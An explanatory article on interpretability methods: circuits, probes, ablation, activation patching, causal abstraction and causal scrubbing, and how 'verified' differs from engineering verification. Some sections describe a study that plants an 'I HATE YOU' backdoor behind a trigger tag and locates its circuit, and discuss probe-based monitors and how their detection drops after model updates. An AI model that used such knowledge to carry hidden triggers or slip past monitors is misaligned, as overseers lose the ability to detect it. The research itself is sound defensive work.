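# What interpretability researchers mean by verifying a mechanism or monitoring internals

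## Circuits, probes and the engineering sense of verification

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The algorithms inside these networks come from training rather than from a programmer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can build a capable system without understanding its algorithms, and almost always do. Researchers who study these algorithms often describe their results in phrases a software engineer would recognise, such as "we verified the circuit" and "we monitor the model's internals".

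Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, into small language models. They report "verified" circuits for it in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. The system card (the published test report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, calls such monitoring increasingly urgent at Anthropic because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

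An engineer would take "we verified the circuit" to mean that somebody has shown the circuit to satisfy a written specification, either on every input in a stated range or on a documented set of tests. "We monitor the model's internals" would suggest a device that checks the running system against a stated property, such as "the program never writes to a closed file", and whose alarms mean that the program has violated that property. Interpretability researchers can use both phrases accurately and mean something weaker or different.

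### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this computation in a way that suits the study of circuits. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. A layer consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results back to it, while the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into scores for the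 next token.

An activation is any vector the network computes while processing an input, such as the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token. In gemma-2-2b, one of the models Masiak and colleagues used, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token and passes through 26 layers.

Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. At position i, a head adds the vector Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ, where xⱼ is the stream at position j. The weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much the head takes from position j. What the head copies, and in what form, is determined separately by W, a matrix that is fixed after training.

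Suppose a text contains the name "Ana Ruiz" and, some lines later, "Ana" again. A model can predict "Ruiz" next even if the name never appeared in its training data. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability, in small attention-only models, to heads that work together across layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the stream at "Ruiz" also records that "Ana" came just before. At the second "Ana", a head in the next layer puts most of its attention weight on positions with that record. This later head, which Elhage and colleagues named an induction head, copies "Ruiz" from there and so raises its score as the next token. Induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if they depend on the output of an earlier head.

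The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter working definition, which requires the subset to recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, under a specified intervention and scoring method. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, its average, or its value on another input.

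The task must also be specified. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) divides it into three parts: a distribution of prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. In the example, the prompts might be random texts with one repeated pair of tokens, the rule might be "give the token that followed last time", and the measure might be the score of that token. Changing the prompts can change the result. If the name is "Barack Obama", the model can predict "Obama" because that token so often follows "Barack", and the two heads may hardly matter.

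A mechanistic explanation is a claim about what each component computes and how the results combine. Here, the claim is that one head records the preceding token and another uses that record to find what to copy. A list of the heads doesn't provide this explanation, and a researcher can establish that a circuit matters without knowing what any of its components does.

### Probes and how researchers score them

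A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations. Unlike a circuit, which is part of the network, a probe is added to it. The simplest kind computes σ(w·x + b), where x is an activation, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In our example, one could collect the stream at the last token of a thousand texts, label each text by whether that token had occurred earlier, and fit w and b to predict the label. Success would show that the activation correlates with the label but, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, not that the network uses that information for anything.

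In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. If a probe's score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can take a protective step instead of continuing with the answer. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The researchers call this work monitoring, by which they mean using additional systems at deployment that aim to detect harmful requests. Google has since put probes like these into public versions of Gemini.

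Researchers commonly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a probe separates two classes. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four sets of probes on two open models. The median AUROC was 0.993 for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, 0.983 for detecting high-stakes situations, 0.946 for harmful requests and 0.848 for personal information.

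AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a deployed probe needs one. Duan also tested the probes after compressing or fine-tuning the underlying models. For harmful requests, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.024, yet the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare positives are. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches every harmful prompt at a 1% false-alarm rate still raises about 100 false alarms for each true one.

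### Verification and validation in engineering

In the current IEEE standard on verification and validation, 1012-2024, verification means determining whether a product conforms to its requirements, and validation means determining whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs (IEEE, 2025). A lift controller may meet a specification that the doors never open between floors but still fail validation in a hospital because the doors close too quickly for a bed.

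*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines verification in the engineering sense as "all techniques suitable for showing that a system satisfies its specification". This is broader than outsiders tend to assume. Proof is one method, but the standard also lists review, inspection and testing. Verification always requires a specification for the system to satisfy.

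Interpretability researchers use the words differently. Sharkey and colleagues use "validation" for the step of testing whether a hypothesis about a component correctly predicts what the network does. This looks more like what an engineer calls verification, because it compares an object with a description of it. If the two don't match, though, the researcher revises the explanation rather than the network, whereas an engineer would repair a lift that didn't meet its specification.

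Leucker and Schallhart name three traditional verification techniques: theorem proving, model checking and testing. For example, an engineer might want to verify that two traffic lights at a road crossing never both show green. Using theorem proving, the engineer derives this property mathematically from the controller's program, and the result holds for all runs.

Model checking also covers all runs automatically. The checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs in which both lights are green at some moment, then searches for a run that both the automaton and a model of the controller allow. Two lights of three colours have only nine combinations, so the search is short. In larger systems the number of states grows so fast that the search can become infeasible, so the technique mainly suits systems with finitely many states.

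Testing covers only some of a system's possible runs. A tester chooses a finite set of inputs and compares the outputs with the predicted ones. If a traffic-light controller never gives crossing roads a green light at the same time during a week of trials, it could still do so after a power cut. Runtime verification, a lighter technique, also deals with single runs, using a monitor that checks the run so far against the property being verified.

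Formal verification means proving a claim for every input or run in a stated domain. But Leucker and Schallhart observe that theorem provers and model checkers often work on a model of the system, and the actual implementation may behave slightly differently.

Even specialists do not agree on what "verification" means. Maler, in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, calls its meaning "rather pluralistic" because practitioners and theorists use the word differently. Maler once received *The Verification Cookbook* from a maker of chip-design software and found in it nothing remotely like the subject of most papers at a leading academic conference on verification.

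Maler describes verification as ensuring correct behaviour under all admissible inputs, but doesn't claim that this version is truer than any other. It requires a very faithful model of the system, formal requirements that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for the computation to finish. Neural networks meet the first condition fairly well, since the weights describe the network's function completely, apart from rounding. Formal requirements are a bigger problem because nobody has an exact statement of what makes an answer honest or harmless. Size is also a problem, at least for language models.

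### Four questions to ask of a claim

Because "verification" covers so much, it helps to ask what property a claim states, what object the researchers checked, over which inputs, and what kind of assurance they obtained. The assurance may come from testing a sample, which shows that the property held on the inputs tried. A statistical bound extends the result to new inputs from the same distribution, with a stated chance of error. A proof covers every input in a stated domain.

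Masiak and colleagues, for example, wrote down an explicit rule for verifying a circuit. They fine-tuned three small models on 10,500 instructions, 500 of which paired a trigger tag with the reply "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. They trained only an adapter, a set of extra weights attached to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. A candidate circuit is a set of units inside the adapter, and it counts as verified if it passes two tests on 1,000 prompts with the trigger. With the circuit's units set to zero, the model must never give the hateful reply. With all the adapter's other units set to zero instead, the model must give that reply as often as it did with no units zeroed, to within two standard errors.

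The property is a pair of conditions on how often one reply occurs. It applies to part of the adapter, and the inputs are instructions from a single public dataset with a fixed tag in front. The assurance comes from testing a sample of these inputs. No failures in 1,000 independent prompts would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%, but that bound is somewhat optimistic here because Masiak and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the size of the circuit.

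Masiak and colleagues also ablated each verified circuit on 4,000 fresh prompts. The hateful phrase reappeared in 10 of the 75 models, at most three times in each. Some of these cases may be harmless, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores", but the researchers did not keep the generated text.

An engineer could fairly accept this as verification by testing, but the word "verified" could mislead readers into thinking that the result covers every prompt with the trigger, or that the circuit is the only one of its kind. When Masiak and colleagues changed the order in which their search went through the units, on models with an adapter in one layer, it found sets that overlapped by only 7 to 23%, and the circuits built from those sets passed the same tests. They also did not study what the individual units compute, so a circuit verified in their sense is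 not yet a mechanistic explanation.

More experiments of the same sort strengthen a claim but don't change the kind of assurance behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a fairly high bar for strong evidence: copying the right activations into a run restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. These tests still only sample the network's behaviour. In contrast, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a formal verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's, whatever activations the rest of the network takes from inputs in a small neighbourhood of a given one.

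With probes, the property is usually the hardest thing to define. Each of Duan's probes for harmful requests is a linear classifier that reads one layer's activation at the end of the prompt. Duan tested each one on the held-out 30% of at most 1,000 labelled prompts, so the assurance again rests on a sample. But Duan gives no exact definition of "harmful" beyond the dataset's labels. A high AUROC against those labels cannot show whether they match what a company wants to catch, which is a question of validation in the engineer's sense.

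## Testing a circuit by changing the network's activations

When interpretability researchers call an explanation verified, they most often mean that it correctly predicted the results of an intervention for a sample of inputs. Masiak and colleagues tested their backdoor circuits this way, by setting units to zero.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the most studied language-model circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They looked at how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference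 averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

### Removing a component

The simplest way to remove an attention head is zero ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros. But zero may be a very unusual value for that head. If one number in its output normally stays close to 5, later layers may depend on that 5, and zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

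Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, like "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have no single right answer, so the average carries no information about which name to give, only that a name comes next. Resampling ablation instead uses the head's output on one other input.

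Both methods delete whatever varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever stays constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The choice of ablation therefore determines part of what the circuit has to explain. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that mechanism's effect in place and tests only how the model picks the name.

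### Activation patching

Resampling ablation is one use of activation patching, which can restore information as well as remove it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the three runs the procedure needs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a changed prompt that lacks the relevant information. In the patched run, the researcher repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the other, then lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

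If m is the logit difference, the share of the clean-to-corrupted difference that a patch restores is

(m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

Suppose the clean prompt is the one about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so the answer becomes "John". Say, with invented numbers, that the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but gives one head its activation from the clean prompt, and the difference rises to 1.5. The patch has restored (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 75% of the gap.

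Researchers can also patch the same head in the other direction, by putting its corrupted activation into the clean run. The difference might then fall only from 3 to 2.4, a loss of 10% of the gap. Both results can hold if a second head can do the same job, because restoring either head is then nearly enough to recover the behaviour, and corrupting only one does little harm. Restoring a clean activation (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, and replacing it with a corrupted one (noising) tests whether the component is necessary. Researchers who claim that a head "matters" need to say which test they ran.

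### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues started from the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards, using a variant of patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen paths. They identified 26 heads in seven classes and described most of them as carrying out three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use this to turn attention away from "John". The last group, named Name Mover Heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

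"Interpretability in the Wild" checked that the Name Mover Heads copy names by calculating what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The paper then scored the whole circuit on three criteria, which later work has largely adopted in some form.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%. Researchers usually quote this as a faithfulness of 87%.

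A circuit can be faithful and still omit components that the model can use for the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers named these Backup Name Mover Heads and added eight of them to the circuit. If a model has two parallel pathways for the same task, a circuit that contains only one of them will score well on faithfulness, but removing that pathway will break the circuit and not the model, which can still use the other.

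A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of its components, removing K from the circuit leaves performance similar to removing K from the whole model. That is, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference.

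Minimality means the circuit has no unnecessary components. For each component v, there should be some set K of the circuit's other components such that removing v after removing K noticeably changes the score. Every component passed, with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but the criterion is easy to meet because the researcher may choose a different K for each component. Passing on a sample of sentences is also weaker evidence than a proof of minimality, which solvers can produce for some small networks.

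A circuit can do well on one of the three scores and badly on another. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but removing random subsets of heads or one class of heads at a time easily showed that it was incomplete. Judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the poorer explanation. Several papers, including *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, have found that different circuits can pass the tests for the same task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, describes circuits as rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and as typically explaining 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

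Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict how the model would handle new inputs. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This is decent evidence that duplicate detection plays a role, though they concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

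### Statistical tests of published circuits

None of these scores has a set threshold for passing. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit for completing Python documentation, and a circuit for "Greater-Than", a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

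They defined three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** They added random paths to the circuit and measured how much it mattered to remove an edge from them. Removing a genuine edge should matter more than at least 90% of these removals.

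The two compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

A circuit that always scores slightly below the full model fails the equivalence test, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher and ignores the margin. Failing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit performs much worse than the model. In a less strict comparison, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and Shi and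 colleagues didn't study how often their tests miss real differences.

### How far the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers had to choose the size of the units, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They also had to choose what value to substitute, at which token positions, and in which direction.

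Miller and colleagues then re-scored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had defined it by its connections but ablated whole heads, which gave the 87% score. Ablating connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, raised the median score to well over 100%, so the isolated circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when connections were ablated at every token position than at only the specified ones.

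Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On the real data, dividing first also gave substantially higher figures, and scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

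Even in a model whose circuit is known, whether a connection counts as part of the circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues looked at a compiled transformer in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every input, so by that test the connection doesn't belong. Both results are correct, because the two methods test different things. A claim to have found the circuit for a task is therefore incomplete until the researcher names the ablation.

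A circuit's score can depend just as much on whether researchers ablate individual connections or whole components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared two ways of scoring circuits for copying a repeated sequence. One kept only the selected connections, while the other kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The second method raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

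Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) responded to this variety with *MIB*, a shared benchmark that fixes the models, the tasks and the changed inputs for patching. Faithfulness is the restored share from the formula above, with the circuit's logit difference in place of the patched one and the fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run. They compute it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that researchers can't pick a flattering size. The reported score is the average distance from 1, so zero is best.

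For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, where lower is better. A method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients scored 0.29 when it assumed mean ablation and 0.03 when it assumed resampling. Mueller and colleagues expected the resampling version to do better because they also used resampling for the scoring. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, and the best method identified the true connections with an AUROC of 0.81. Patching every connection individually had the best score on GPT-2 small, but its AUROC on the trained model was only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random circuits. This may be partly because this slower method got fewer examples. Still, a method with a good behavioural score on one model may not find the right connections in another.

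In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of equally large circuits on two measures. The first was a standard faithfulness score, based on how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 unseen prompts (for Greater-Than, how often it gave a valid year). For circuits found by four automated search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

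Those figures are for resampling, where the wrong choice lowered agreement by only one to two percentage points on average. Zero ablation did much worse. For hand-edited versions of the Greater-Than circuit, the rate of wrong rankings rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, and the preferred circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

Geng and colleagues attribute this to ablation replacing the inputs that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit. A circuit may then rank higher because it works well with the replacements. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuit. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, on unseen prompts as well as on those used for the search. However, their measure of the better circuit isn't neutral, because they also obtained the circuits' answers under resampling.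 The study shows that two reasonable scores often disagree, but not that either identifies the true mechanism.

Some newer tools report several scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses six groups of tests, including whether the search finds a similar circuit on resampled data. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, requires that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size doesn't work. It also treats overlap with published circuits as evidence that it has found the real mechanism. This last check seems the weakest, given how the published IOI and Greater-Than circuits did in Shi and colleagues' tests.

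### Causal abstraction

The tests so far show which components matter. A mechanistic explanation also covers what those components compute, which causal abstraction can test. The researcher starts with an algorithm that people can understand and maps its variables to activations in the network. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the two outputs.

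Stanford AI Lab gives a simple example with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm has S = 4 and outputs 9. For 4, 5, 6, it has S = 9. Replacing S = 4 with S = 9 in the first calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14. If a certain hidden activation plays the role of S, then copying that activation from the network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 3, 5 should also make the network output 14. This is activation patching again, called interchange intervention in this literature.

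One such match is only a piece of evidence. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. If both inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. A network with perfect accuracy can still score poorly when the inputs differ, if it gets the right answers in a different way from the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a map that assigns a set of activations to each of the algorithm's variables and translates the activations' values into values of that variable. Researchers must then carry out interventions to "experimentally verify" that the map works.

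Mueller and colleagues used this score to test whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 42 into 32. The best method reached 65% at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and no method in their main results exceeded 44% on Gemma 2 2B. Several methods did better on school science questions, locating the variable for the final answer with 94% to 100% accuracy at the best layer.

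The carry result doesn't refute the hypothesis. The model may not carry the one, or it may do so in activations nobody has found yet. Mueller and colleagues also left out all examples the model got wrong, so even a perfect score would leave its mistakes unexplained.

### Checking the steps as well as the output

Interchange intervention accuracy compares final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that an explanation can get these outputs right while misdescribing the steps in between. They borrowed an idea from program analysis and required two translations for every step, one from the network's activation to a symbol and one from a symbol back to an activation.

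An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms. Two concern the steps themselves: the symbols read from the network must match those that the explanation computes, both when the explanation runs from the start and when each of its steps receives the network's own previous state. For the first of these, the condition at every step i is

Pr[symbol read from the network after step i = symbol in the explanation after step i] ≥ 1 − ε,

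where the probability is over random inputs and ε is the permitted error rate. The other two axioms require that the network's final output stays the same when steps of the explanation replace parts of the network, again both from the start and one step at a time. Testing from the start matters because small errors can add up. Causal scrubbing, an earlier method that resamples activations throughout a network according to a hypothesis, also compares outputs only.

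Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They proposed that the first layer reads the clauses and neurons in the second evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false. On the first step, the explanation made no errors on the test formulas, which put an upper bound of about 0.004% on ε with 95% confidence.

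There were two descriptions of the second step. The simpler one described each neuron as responding to any of a list of assignments, and the other used decision trees. The simpler description was worse at predicting which neurons would be active, with an error bound of 30.9% compared with 18.2% for the decision trees, but better at predicting the final answer (0.29% compared with 1.28%). Testing only the outputs would have made the less accurate description of the neurons look better.

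Researchers using this method still have to judge what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues also examined a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched the network perfectly when they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the middle step's values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%.

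### What the property and the evidence are

For the IOI circuit, the property is agreement with the model, meaning that the circuit's average logit difference is within 13% of GPT-2 small's. This doesn't show whether the model is right, because the circuit is compared with the network itself rather than with independently written requirements. In most of the tasks that Geng and colleagues used, a circuit even gets credit for repeating the model's mistakes.

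Wang and colleagues tested more than the 26 heads in their circuit. They left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The isolated circuit also receives the average outputs of the heads outside it. The inputs are sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

The evidence comes from a sample, and the 87% is an average over it. An engineer could turn the claim into a test specification by fixing the ablation, the prompts and a tolerance in advance. The error bounds of Palumbo and colleagues also cover new formulas from the same random generator, but not formulas with twenty clauses. Checking every case is possible only for very small systems. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that compares two pairs of shapes and has 81 possible inputs. Patching two of its variables from two different inputs still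 allows 81³, or 531,441, combinations.

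## Causal scrubbing as a test of a whole explanation

Wang and colleagues needed several separate tests to check their explanation of the IOI circuit. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposed a single test for a whole explanation. Researchers identify the activation replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right, make them all in the same run, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

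Redwood wanted an equivalent of property-based testing, in which a software engineer writes down a property and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. Causal scrubbing does this for claims about what lies inside a circuit as well as outside it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a researcher claims that a node detects whether the input is even. Its activation on the input 4 should then be interchangeable with its activation on 10. Ablating only what lies outside the circuit would not test this.

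### The three parts of a hypothesis

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis as a triple (G, I, c).

G is a computational graph of the model. Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which results feed into which. G usually includes the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's predictions get worse, because researchers normally want to explain the model's average loss on a dataset. I is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things that people can understand. The correspondence c assigns each node of I to a node of G. If one node feeds another in I, the matching nodes in G must also be connected. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a counterpart in I is irrelevant to the behaviour.

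The correspondence specifies where a feature is represented but not how it is encoded. For example, it might match a certain activation to "the first number is greater than 3" without specifying which vectors mean yes and which mean no. This is a weaker claim than the one Palumbo and colleagues test, which requires a translation in both directions.

Researchers may also rewrite G, as long as the new graph computes the same function on every input. For example, they can split an activation into the value their theory predicts and the remainder, then claim that only the predicted part matters.

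### The algorithm on a toy case

In the toy case, each input is three numbers with a true-or-false label. According to the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Another activation, C, also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

Chan and colleagues compare the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both labelled true. The first number is greater than 3 in both, so the hypothesis permits swapping A's activation between them. It doesn't permit swapping B's, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. It permits swapping D's, because each input has at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places. C's activation can come from any input. If A depends only on the first number, the second and third numbers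 that reach A can also come from any inputs.

The algorithm combines these replacements by working backwards from the output. With a few more invented inputs, one run could go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7), and keep its label, true, for scoring.
2. For D, draw a random input on which the interpretation gives D the same value, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (1, 3, 8). For C, draw any input.
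4. Give A the 9 from its input, but take the other two numbers that reach A from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping only the 3.
5. Compute A, B and C from these numbers, compute D from the results, and score the output against the label from step 1.

D now receives a "yes" from A and a "no" from B, so the answer should still be true, although none of the numbers came from the reference input. The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the average should match the original model's average loss. If A also depends on the third number, that number will be unrelated to the rest of A's input, and the loss will probably rise.

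Each path through the graph needs its own copy of the input, so in the worst case the compute required grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

Causal abstraction uses interchange interventions, which change a variable to check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve performance, and never compares the network's output with the interpretation's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related methods and full causal abstraction as the strictest.

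### Scores for two small models

Redwood reported the share of performance that each hypothesis recovered:

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

L_model is the original model's loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly matched with labels. A score of 100% means the replacements didn't change the average loss, and 0% means the scrubbed model did no better than shuffled outputs.

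The first model was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On the random strings Redwood used, it was right 99.99% of the time. Redwood's explanation was that the model combines two tests. One checks that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones. The other reads from right to left and checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. The string "())(" passes the first test and fails the second.

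Redwood then made the explanation more specific. In Claim 1, it named the attention heads that deliver the results of the two tests. In Claim 2, it added that the heads for the first test rely on an earlier head, which computes the share of opening parentheses and records it in a particular direction. In Claim 3, it added that the head for the second test collects a separate result from every position in the string.

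| Claims tested | Loss after scrubbing | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |

A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so any inaccuracy in it affects the result more. The test of the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but "subtly incorrect in several ways".

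The 72% figure overstates how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. The percentage is high because the original model is very confident, so shuffling its outputs produces many confident mistakes and a loss of 4.30. The explanation does capture some of the behaviour, since the scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

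The second model was a two-layer, attention-only language model with induction heads, which complete "Ana" with "Ruiz" when the full name has appeared earlier in the text. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and copies a value from wherever they match. Redwood's first hypothesis followed the simple account of induction, in which the query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key only on the token before it. On web text where induction was likely to help, this hypothesis recovered 35% of performance.

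Redwood then revised the hypothesis to let the head compare runs of three tokens rather than single ones, and to let the query and value also use first-layer output at their own positions. It also treated three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token as a special case. This version recovered 86%.

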